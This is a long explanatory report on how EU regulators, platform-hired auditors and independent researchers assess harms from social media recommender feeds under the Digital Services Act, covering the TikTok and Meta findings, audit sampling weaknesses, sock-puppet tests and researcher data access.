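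Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that, for the November finding, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the "what I eat in a day" genre. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Officials said that they had not needed the exact algorithm. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not adapt to them, so outsiders cannot yet check the results, although TikTok can inspect and challenge the evidence.

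The proposal to rely on what users say they want addresses a real weakness in using viewing time, because users may pause on a video that distresses them. But few people tell a feed what they want. On Instagram, 0.029% of users pressed "Not Interested" between November 2023 and April 2024, according to the court documents. Without viewing time, a feed would have little information about most people's preferences unless the company asked them more questions. It also wouldn't protect a girl who deliberately likes every dieting video she sees. The Commission itself says likes help create rabbit holes, so TikTok would probably still need to limit repetition.

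TikTok rejects both findings. A spokesperson called the February one "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), and the company said the November findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how its platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Meta has the right to see the Commission's file and reply in writing. Some lawyers also have doubts, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and the announcement partly symbolic.

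All three findings are still preliminary, and the Commission has not issued a final decision or a fine in any of these cases. Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken a year or more. Companies may change their products before a final decision, as TikTok did with the Lite rewards, but they have more reason to resist changing infinite scroll and personalised ranking, which are much more valuable to them than the rewards were.

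### What changed between the first reports and 2026

When the platforms published their first assessments in 2024, civil society groups complained that the reports covered bad content at length but included little about design. Meta had assessed 122 separate risks, and Tech Policy Press' *Reading the systemic risk assessments for major speech platforms* credits it with a lot of work. But Liberties and EPD, two European groups that work on civil rights and democracy, found that Meta relied so heavily on its own content rules that it looked for violations of them and neglected harms caused by the platform. They also found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical, although the two services have different users and show them different things. In a brief, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, also asked companies to focus on design, disclose more and involve outsiders properly.

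National regulators were less critical. Their joint board considered the platforms' mitigations effective in its first report, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. That judgement is hard to accept because the companies had published so little evidence. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the board's report, argues that the board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and make more use of research by academics and civil society.

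The second round contained more numbers, but many were hard to interpret. Meta reported that in the first quarter of 2025 it removed 6.8 million items from Facebook under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and found 98.9% of them before anyone complained. Neither figure measures how many such posts remained or how many children saw them. A more useful figure would be how many of every 10,000 views by teenagers were of such posts, before and after a change in the feed.

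Meta's risk reports and its internal data differ most on account suggestions. In its 2025 reports, Meta acknowledges that these suggestions might connect "bad actors" to minors, and describes "specialized tooling" for identifying suspicious users. According to the plaintiffs, an internal audit in 2022 found that in a single day Instagram had recommended to minors 1.4 million adult accounts suspected of inappropriate interactions with children. Meta may well have improved the feature since then, but its risk reports contain no comparable count that would show whether it has.

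Liberties and EPD described the second round of reports as consolidation rather than learning. They said recommender systems were the part of the risk that outsiders were least able to assess. ECNL (2026), a European civil liberties group, found a similar problem in later reports. TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium in Year 3" but published nothing substantial about how it reached that rating.

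Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, by the 2026 round, most companies were comparing their protections for children with guidelines the Commission had issued in July 2025. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Snapchat added two risks to its list, access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Companies also wrote much more about generative AI. Google, for example, added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. These updates are useful, but Scott and Jahangir note that the reports still do not address whether users are safe. Outside auditors check the assessments and sometimes disagree with them.

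A company can also report a risk for years without doing much about it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect people from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified that risk in its assessments, and the Commission said the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four annual reports.

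## What do auditors hired under EU law check?

A platform that rates its own risks has reasons to rate them low, so Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to hire an independent auditor to check its work at least once a year. The auditor checks the risk assessment and nearly all of the platform's other duties under the Act, such as handling complaints, labelling advertisements and explaining the recommender system. It also checks any promises the platform has made by signing a voluntary code.

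### Who pays, and what the platform must do next

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as Zornetta explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026). Article 37 is meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor must have technical expertise and be independent of the platform. It may not take a fee that depends on the result, sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

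The platform must answer the auditor's questions and give it access to all relevant data and premises. In principle, an auditor can see what outside researchers can't, such as the ranking code, A/B test results and records of what the feed showed to children.

The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it cannot reach a conclusion, which auditors call a disclaimer of opinion, it must explain why. When an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has a month to write an "audit implementation report" saying what it will do. The platform may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken. A negative opinion does not lead to a fine by itself. However, the platform must publish the audit within about three months, and the European Commission can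 take the results into account when it supervises the platform, according to a summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules for these audits. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, and justify their sample sizes. They are required to test a platform's algorithms only if they still have "reasonable doubts" after their other checks.

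### Techniques made for controls that stay put

In the first round of audits, auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditing things other than past accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques in the standard that come from financial auditing. The examples here show how an auditor might apply them to a feed.

- **Inspection:** reading documents, settings or samples of code, such as the company's description of its ranking formula.
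- **Observation:** watching staff carry out a procedure, such as approving a change to the feed.
- **Inquiry:** asking managers and other knowledgeable people how something works.
- **Confirmation:** getting a fact directly from a third party, such as an advertiser.
- **Re-performance:** repeating a procedure independently, such as switching off personalisation to see whether the feed changes.

These techniques suit a control that stays the same. If a company requires two signatures on every large payment, and the auditor finds the rule working in March, it will probably still be working in June. By June, however, a feed may have new weights and a model trained on new data.

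The company's own documents can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok told users why it had recommended each video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of this feature would not have found the error.

Auditors also use small samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compares the sampling methods in the first 19 audit reports. The accountancy firm EY typically checked 25 items from any group of more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found a fault. KPMG took larger random samples where it thought the risk was higher, and Deloitte relied partly on its auditors' judgement. Neither firm explained its choices fully enough for a reader to assess them.

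A sample of 25 is reasonable for checking a process that should work the same way every time, but poor for finding a rare fault. If 1 item in 100 is faulty, a random sample of 25 has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of containing no faulty items. If 1 in 20 is faulty, the auditor will still miss the problem 28% of the time. On a platform with ten million young users, a fault that affects 1 in 100 of them affects 100,000.

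### What the first audits checked

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, KPMG and Deloitte, three of the Big Four accountancy firms, carried out 17 of them. Solarova and colleagues compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to see how the auditors checked three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
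|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed makes recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings had worked throughout the audit period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Said YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Left TikTok's methods of determining age unexamined, citing an EU investigation |
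| Target no advertisements using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were responsible by contract for their data | Tested that the system blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

The checks in each row differ too much for a reader to compare the platforms using the auditors' opinions. Some checks are also weak. If Meta treats a user's stated age as reliable, a 12-year-old who claims to be 25 counts as an adult, and the auditor will find nothing wrong. Blocking keywords would not stop an advertiser from reaching people with an illness through their other interests.

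Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on evidence that was no stronger. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish a pattern, and TikTok may have deserved its results. But if admitting uncertainty leads to worse opinions, platforms have a reason to hire auditors who admit less uncertainty.

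The audits differ first in their definitions. The DSA requires the choice between feeds to be "directly and easily accessible", for example, but does not define the phrase. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the definitions that platforms gave their auditors. Pinterest promised a pop-up on the home page and a choice "with one click". For Snapchat, "easily accessible" meant only that the option was available to all users. TikTok blacked out its definition in the published report. The institute considers the audit of YouTube's recommender duties the most robust, because EY checked whether the recommendations changed. For Facebook, EY appears to have worked mostly from documents and one sample change to a recommender.

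Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* traces part of the problem to the contracts. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. In its Facebook audit, EY therefore copied the text of each legal duty as its test, adding Meta's definition where Meta had supplied one. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save a user's choice of a feed without profiling. EY did not mention this issue, perhaps because it had never worked out what a real choice would require.

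These definitions are still useful to outsiders. For instance, Facebook's audit disclosed that someone had to post clearly illegal content seven times in a year before Facebook counted it as "frequent". The penalty was a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient.

When EY audited YouTube's risk assessment, it inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for each score, but it does not seem to have asked whether YouTube had found the right risks. EY also said it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel regards these statements as surrender. EY did inspect some code and documents, so it may only have meant that it was not vouching for everything the algorithms do. But a platform's risk assessment has to cover the design of its recommender system, so an auditor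 that offers no assurance about that design cannot say much about whether the assessment is right.

The auditors gave no conclusion on some duties because the Commission was investigating those matters. This applied to 14 provisions in EY's audit of Facebook and six in KPMG's audit of TikTok. In both audits, these provisions included the duties to protect minors and to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY said that Facebook had "cooperated fully", so lack of access was not the reason in Facebook's case.

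### X replaces its auditor

X hired a different kind of firm, FTI Consulting, for its first audit. The Commission had been investigating X's handling of systemic risks since December 2023, but FTI still gave its opinions. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that FTI was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce these risks.

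According to FTI, X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data, but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard. FTI expected it also to consider whether leaving the posts up might add to the risk, as a safety engineer would.

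FTI's audit of X also had weaknesses. The firm cut back its planned tests of the recommender because the experts it needed were unavailable, and most of its criticisms concerned X's procedures rather than what X showed people. The audit still produced information that the Commission and the public could use.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. For its second audit, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation. X could have predicted this, because BDO belonged to an industry group that had advised auditors to withhold such conclusions. But X may have had other reasons for the change, such as cost, and the DSA allows platforms to switch auditors.

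### The auditors' reasons

That group, the European Contact Group, also includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte. It advised auditors in a position paper that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. Auditors have three main reasons for caution, one of which Albert infers.

In 2024, nobody had established what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like. That is a good reason for auditors to explain their opinions carefully, but it doesn't justify withholding an opinion only when the Commission is investigating a platform. Benchmarks were just as unsettled for platforms that weren't under investigation, and auditors gave most of those a positive opinion or a positive one with comments. An auditor can also choose a benchmark and publish it, as FTI did when it used standard readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in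 plain language.

The Commission may have evidence that the auditor has not seen, but an auditor can say that its opinion rests on the evidence available to it. The auditor also has a right to the platform's data, which is presumably the source of much of what the Commission knows about a feed. In 2024, for example, an auditor could have asked for the data on children's night-time use that the Commission later criticised TikTok and Meta for ignoring.

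*An auditor could face legal claims if the Commission later contradicts it.* Albert thinks this is the unstated reason, and it is the most understandable of the three. Approving a risk assessment shortly before the Commission condemns it could do an auditor serious harm. But auditors already accept that risk when they give a positive opinion on a platform that is not yet under investigation. If liability is the real obstacle, lawmakers could protect auditors who give an honest, well-reasoned opinion that turns out to be wrong.

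Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for auditors to skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the issue. An investigation and any appeals can last for years, so a platform could go without an independent opinion on its most serious problems for most of that time.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in the 23 reports that services published in late 2025. The counts are useful, although KPMG is not neutral, because it audits several of these services.

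| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative opinions on recommender duties | 13–25%, depending on the duty | 0% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The first three rows add up to 100%, so they must leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. When X replaced FTI with BDO, the negative opinions on X's systemic risk duties became disclaimers and dropped out of the count, although X had refused to make the changes FTI wanted. Four of the 23 services were also new to the audits.

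The overall opinions are even less informative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative one, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, had a fully positive result, and Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions. Many of the duties are administrative, so this does not mean that Wikipedia is more dangerous for children. The duty that services failed most often was to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content.

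On the duty to reduce systemic risks, KPMG's percentages correspond to seven positive opinions, ten positive with comments, two negative and four with no conclusion. Neither negative opinion was about X, so at least one other auditor had become willing to give a client a negative opinion on this duty. Another auditor gave a negative opinion on manipulative design, citing endless scrolling and time-limited offers. KPMG does not name the service, but the offers suggest a shopping site.

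By 1 December 2026, platforms had not published all of that year's reports, so there is no full count of opinions. Pornhub's result repeats the pattern of the X case. The site again declined to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI, which audits Pornhub too, rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

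The 2026 audits also cover more. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact, KPMG staff expected auditors to check compliance with the EU's code on disinformation for the first time and possibly to use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors as a benchmark. The guidelines are not binding, but they include expectations about recommender systems and default settings, so auditors should find it harder to say that no benchmark exists. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so their first audits are still to come.

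### Has an audit changed a feed?

None of these studies traces a change in how a feed ranks posts to an auditor's finding. The most likely sign of an effect is the fall in negative audit opinions on recommender duties. KPMG says that most services now offer a feed without profiling and describe the main factors in their recommendations. Some may have made these improvements because an auditor had given them a negative opinion. If so, the audits had some effect on what users can choose. But a platform can meet both duties without changing its ordinary feed, and auditors still complained in 2025 that many platforms did not explain how much weight each factor carried.

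The auditors' recommendations are unlikely to lead to larger changes. Albert describes most of those on systemic risk as vague and procedural. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to assess a new feature before launch, but did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed. A clearer policy might prevent a bad launch, but the next audit would not show whether it had. In contrast, the Commission objected to a specific feature, the rewards in TikTok Lite, and got TikTok to suspend it within days.

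An audit could still have influenced a feed without anyone outside the company knowing. Staff who want a safer design can use an upcoming audit to persuade their managers, and that would not appear in a published report.

### Proposed remedies

Some other EU audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically, so that a firm does not grow too close to its client. The DSA has a weak version of this rule, a ten-year limit that lawmakers could shorten. But rotation would not have helped in the X case, where changing the auditor was the problem. As long as platforms choose the replacement, a critical firm can expect to lose the work. Replacing EY with KPMG would also achieve little if both follow the same industry guidance.

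A public body could instead appoint the auditor, with the platforms paying through a levy. Solarova and colleagues say a related idea, publicly funded audit bodies, deserves more attention. Public appointment would address the conflict of interest much better than rotation, because X could not have dismissed FTI. It might not improve the audits, though, since an accountancy firm chosen by the Commission could still inspect 25 documents and give no assurance about the algorithm.

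Requiring behavioural tests would address that weakness. Solarova and colleagues propose running test accounts that differ only in age for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and comparing how many personalised advertisements the minors and the adults see. If the minors do not see significantly fewer than the adults, they would conclude that the platform profiles minors. That conclusion seems hasty, because a test with too few accounts could miss a real difference. They acknowledge that test accounts are costly to build, do not behave much like real people, and often give results that other researchers cannot reproduce. They want the tests to supplement ordinary audits, which are still needed to check things like security and management.

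A hired auditor could avoid some of these difficulties by using the platform's records. Suppose a platform has promised that no more than 3 in any 20 videos shown to a teenager will be about body image. The auditor could draw 10,000 teenagers' feeds at random each month, with the names removed, and count how many broke the limit. If 1% of teenagers' feeds broke it, the sample would contain about 100 cases. The auditor would also have to check the platform's labels, since the count would miss mislabelled videos.

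Behavioural tests seem the most valuable of the three remedies for feeds, because neither rotation nor public appointment would by itself produce evidence about what children see. Tests may also be the easiest to introduce. The Commission wrote the detailed audit rules and could probably revise them to require tests of every recommender system, whether or not the auditor has doubts. Public appointment would require lawmakers to amend the DSA, which has platforms hire their own auditors.

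## What can outsiders learn by testing a feed?

Academics, journalists and campaign groups also test feeds, without being hired by the platforms. They can't demand the ranking code, but they can record what a feed shows to a particular kind of user, which hired auditors have seldom done. Their findings depend heavily on how they set up the test.

### From a worry to a testable claim

"TikTok is bad for young people's mental health" is too broad to test. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, a paper for a Berlin think tank, proposed breaking such worries down into *risk scenarios*. Their method has four steps:

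1. **Plan.** The auditors study how the platform works and decide whom to involve, including people the risk affects.
2. **Define scenarios.** They describe specific ways in which the platform might harm someone, and choose which ones to test.
3. **Develop measurements.** They decide which part of the platform to examine and how to record what it does.
4. **Evaluate.** They analyse the results, report them in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and recommend mitigations.

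Each scenario specifies who is affected, what sets them apart, what harm they suffer, how the platform is involved, and what the wider effects might be. In one example, TikTok's For You feed shows far too many videos about self-harm to someone in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis, which worsens a mental health crisis among young adults. The scenario resembles a loss scenario in STPA, but an outsider can write it without knowing how the company is run.

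Outsiders can test the middle of that scenario by counting the self-harm videos the feed shows to an account that behaves like such a person. They would first have to decide how many is too many. They could not learn from recorded feeds whether the videos had made young adults in general less healthy.

Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority, according to how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and what the platform already does about it. They reject FMEA's method of multiplying severity by probability because they consider it "borderline cynical" to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem. Poisoning by a fake medicine that the feed has promoted gets high priority, even if few people would take it. Advertisements that make people insecure about their bodies get normal priority on most platforms, because other media carry them too. Normal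 priority seems too low for these advertisements, since a feed can repeat the message far more often than a magazine can.

### Four ways to record what people see

Researchers can set up **test accounts**, also called sock puppets, and write software that uses them to scroll, search or linger while recording what the feed recommends. If two accounts differ in only one respect and their feeds differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the gap to that one difference. They don't need the platform's help, but they have to guess how real people behave.

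**Donated data** show real behaviour. Under EU data protection law, people can ask a platform for their own records and pass them on to researchers, but few do. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users who had answered a survey to donate their data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those dropped out, probably because of privacy worries, leaving 227 people (14%). Someone who watches a lot of videos about self-harm may be especially reluctant to share their viewing history. TikTok also provides only the last 180 days of viewing.

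**Browser tools** are extensions that volunteers install to record what a site shows them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used one called RegretsReporter to study YouTube. An extension can capture recommendations that the volunteer ignored, which a viewing history would leave out. But it generally can't record what appears in a phone app, where many teenagers watch videos.

**Surveys** can capture how people felt, which the other methods miss. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre for children and adolescents. 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited videos promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle, and 59% said TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. The survey relied on patients' recollections and had no comparison group, and patients can't know why the feed chose a video. The results are still a good reason to test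 what the feed shows to similar teenagers.

### What a ratio of 6 leaves open

Suppose researchers register two accounts as 14-year-olds and watch 200 recommended videos on each. On one account they linger on dieting videos, and on the other, the control, they spend the same time on every video. The first account receives 18 dieting videos and the control receives 3.

*ratio = (18 ÷ 200) ÷ (3 ÷ 200) = 9% ÷ 1.5% = 6*

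The feed seems to respond to lingering, but the ratio is less precise than it looks. If the control had happened to receive 6 dieting videos, the ratio would be 3. Even if each video were an independent draw, the true ratio could plausibly lie between about 2 and 20. The draws are not independent, because the feed reacts to what the account has already watched, so the researchers would need several accounts of each kind.

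The ratio also doesn't show how many dieting videos a user would see. According to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), the median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day. At that rate, the lingering account would see about eight dieting videos a day and the control one or two. The ratio also doesn't show whether the videos were clustered. Eighteen in 200 is an average of fewer than 2 in 20, but this feed could still have far exceeded a cap of 3 in any 20.

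A test account also cannot show how many real teenagers linger on dieting videos. Among a million teenage users, it might be 10,000 or 200,000. Nor can the test measure harm, because the account is run by software and has no body image to damage. An account that lingered on football videos would probably be shown more of them, and few people would object. The ratio matters only if there is separate evidence that seeing many dieting videos is bad for people.

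### What recent tests have found

The closest real test to this example concerns mental health. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". An AI model then judged whether each recommended video was about mental health, and the accounts responded in one of three ways:

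| What the account did | Share of its feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer | about 45% |
| Watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental health videos and watched others for longer | 11–13% |

The wording of the search made little difference to these shares, but it did affect the balance between supportive and harmful videos. Accounts that had asked for help and then lingered received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more harmful ones. Every group received some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

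Every account searched on the first day, so the study can't show how many mental health videos an account that had never searched would have received. It therefore can't establish that a single search has a lasting effect, which Jamie and colleagues conclude because even the accounts that skipped these videos kept receiving them. The label "potentially harmful" is also broad. The largest groups of videos it covered encouraged people to diagnose themselves or offered "toxic positivity", cheerfulness that brushes aside real distress. When the researchers compared the AI model with a human on a sample of 100 videos, it was only moderately good at spotting harmful ones. Its errors matter less for the comparison between 45% and 11–20%, which is the study's firmest result.

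A larger test found little lasting amplification. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, registered 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos. In one phase, the accounts scrolled, searched for terms such as "casino", "blood" and "lose weight", and then scrolled again. An AI model labelled a sample of the search results and classified between 35 and 56% as harmful. After the searches, the share of harmful videos in the feed was within a few percentage points of its earlier level.

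These accounts paused for no more than a second between scrolls, so they gave TikTok little sign of interest. The result is good evidence that a search alone does not change the feed for long, but we can infer little from it about what a teenager who lingers on videos would see. Similarly, in the mental health test, accounts that searched but did not linger saw far fewer mental health videos from the second day. Both tests suggest that TikTok's feed depends more on what people watch than on what they search for.

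Saffari and Pierri describe their figures as upper bounds on what the feed can show under simple rules of behaviour. But a real teenager who lingered might see more. The figures also depend on a broad definition of harm, in which sexually suggestive videos were the largest category. The AI model's agreement with native speakers was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

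Tests give conflicting results on whether a feed protects children who give their real age. When the Swedish accounts only scrolled, about 9% of the videos shown to 13-year-olds were of types that TikTok restricts to adults, compared with about 25% for 40-year-olds. But the 13-year-olds saw no less of the content that TikTok bans for everyone. In another audit, cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, 13-year-olds' accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram were shown harmful videos sooner and more often than older users' accounts were. The tests used different definitions of harm and were run on different dates, so none is conclusive for all feeds, and special teen accounts need separate tests.

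On X, researchers can clearly define "amplification" as what the ranked feed shows more of than the time-ordered feed. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts there in November 2024, around the US presidential election. In each account, an AI model played one of 14 characters and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The ranked feed showed more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the time-ordered one, but not significantly more left-leaning posts. Changing the age, gender or location on a profile made little difference on average, though it did affect what some characters saw, and the direction of the effect varied between them. X's ranking has probably changed since then.

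### Do test accounts behave like people?

Most test accounts don't behave like typical users. Those in the mental health test watched 40 videos a day, less than half as many as the median user, and spent about seven seconds even on the videos they were meant to skip. Some tests simplify behavior on purpose. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 accounts on X that followed only media and political figures, or nobody at all, so that other interests would not affect the results. This makes it easier to tell what caused a difference, but it also makes the accounts less realistic.

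*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Vombatkere and colleagues that used both bots and donated data. The study found that TikTok tailored only 30 to 50% of videos to the user's interests and actions. The actions that most affected what the feed showed were similar to those identified in an earlier study that used only bots. This is some reassurance that bots can reveal which actions a feed responds to, but it doesn't show that bots are shown as much harmful material as real users are.

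Researchers in China compared test accounts with real children more directly. For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), they surveyed 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 and used the answers to design accounts on Douyin and Kwai, two large Chinese video apps. About 6% of the 168,165 videos they collected were harmful, by their definition. At that rate, someone watching 90 videos a day would see five or six harmful ones, so nearly every regular user should have seen at least one. More than two-thirds of the pupils in each age group said they had. The others may have forgotten, not thought the videos harmful, or had milder feeds than the test accounts.

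Among the 14- and 15-year-olds, 65% said such videos rarely or never made them uncomfortable. The researchers suspect that these pupils have come to regard harmful videos as normal. Or the videos may have had little effect on many of them. About a third of all the pupils reported strong effects on their emotions and values, and a test account could not have revealed that difference between pupils.

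A platform may also recognise a bot and treat it differently. When Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their test accounts, they found signs that in some tests the recommender had not used the accounts' likes and follows. Researchers who did not check might wrongly conclude that liking a video has no effect. AI agents behave more flexibly than scripted bots, but researchers still have to show that the agents behave like the people they imitate. Researchers could have test accounts replay donated viewing histories.

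### Does publishing a test change the feed?

Repeating an audit is harder than it sounds. Re-running earlier audits of TikTok took Mosnar and colleagues about nine person-months, because the site had changed and some of the old methods had flaws. More than three years after the first of those audits, watching a video had replaced following an account as the strongest influence on recommendations. But the researchers could also get completely different findings by choosing another measure. A different result may therefore reflect a change in the algorithm, the videos or the method.

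Three other comparisons over time bear on whether harmful recommendations became rarer.

| What researchers looked for | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State videos on YouTube | 2016: possible to find, though not easily | 2020: YouTube appeared to have acted against them |
| Self-harm and suicide videos in the feeds of new teenage accounts on TikTok | 2023: appeared within hours | 2025: still appeared within hours |
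| Harmful videos involving teenagers on Chinese apps | July 2025: 13–15% of recommendations | December 2025: 3–4% |

Meßmer and Degeling cite Dhiraj Murthy's YouTube comparison and note that its method could not show what users with a viewing history would see. Amnesty International ran both TikTok tests, which Saffari and Pierri mention. Publicity does not seem to have solved the problem on TikTok in two years.

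The clearest improvement was in China, where it followed a nationwide government crackdown in September 2025. The figures come from only two accounts, with no comparison group unaffected by the crackdown, but the fall was large, appeared in both accounts and lasted until at least December. In tests, the software that labelled the videos wrongly flagged 3 to 4% of harmless ones, so many of the videos it still flagged as harmful after the crackdown may have been false alarms.

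Publicity may have helped in one case. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on more than 100 automated TikTok accounts and showed how watch time could lead to a run of depressing videos. TikTok began to break up clusters of similar videos that same year. The timing does not prove that the newspaper caused the change, and in 2026 the European Commission still considered TikTok's safeguard ineffective. There is little evidence that publication alone makes a feed safer, and a government order looks more effective.

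More frequent tests would help, and they are getting cheaper. Saffari and Pierri paid about $50 for an AI model to label roughly 5,000 videos. Publishing a test's methods makes it easier for others to repeat, but also makes it easier for the platform to adapt. EU officials didn't give TikTok that help, because they kept their tests secret.

### Getting data from the platforms

Most platforms ban test accounts in their terms of service. Morosini and colleagues relied on an American court decision that, as they read it, lets researchers break such terms, and they had a law clinic check their plans. A platform can still close the accounts. Researchers also can't ethically test harmful videos on real children. AI models refuse to label some of the most explicit videos, so tests that use them may undercount those videos.

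Platforms have withdrawn tools that researchers relied on. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, lead author on the taskforce's report, asks who will be able to check whether the protections Meta has promised American teenagers work.

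In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data for studying systemic risks. It offers two routes, which the Irish regulator explains in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. For public data, such as public posts, researchers apply directly to the platform. For data that only the platform holds, they apply to a national regulator, which checks whether they meet seven conditions. They must:

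- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who is funding the work
- keep the data secure and confidential
- ask only for data that the research needs
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- publish the results free of charge

The public route has existed since 2023, but it works unevenly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. The data researchers receive can also differ from what users see, a serious flaw in a tool for studying feeds. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that X has challenged a German court decision that would force it to share data with researchers.

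Researchers could first apply for platforms' private data in October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules in July. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application made on the first day. The researchers wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including user reports and internal guidelines for moderators. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. It refused the application in February 2026 on five of the seven conditions. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages.

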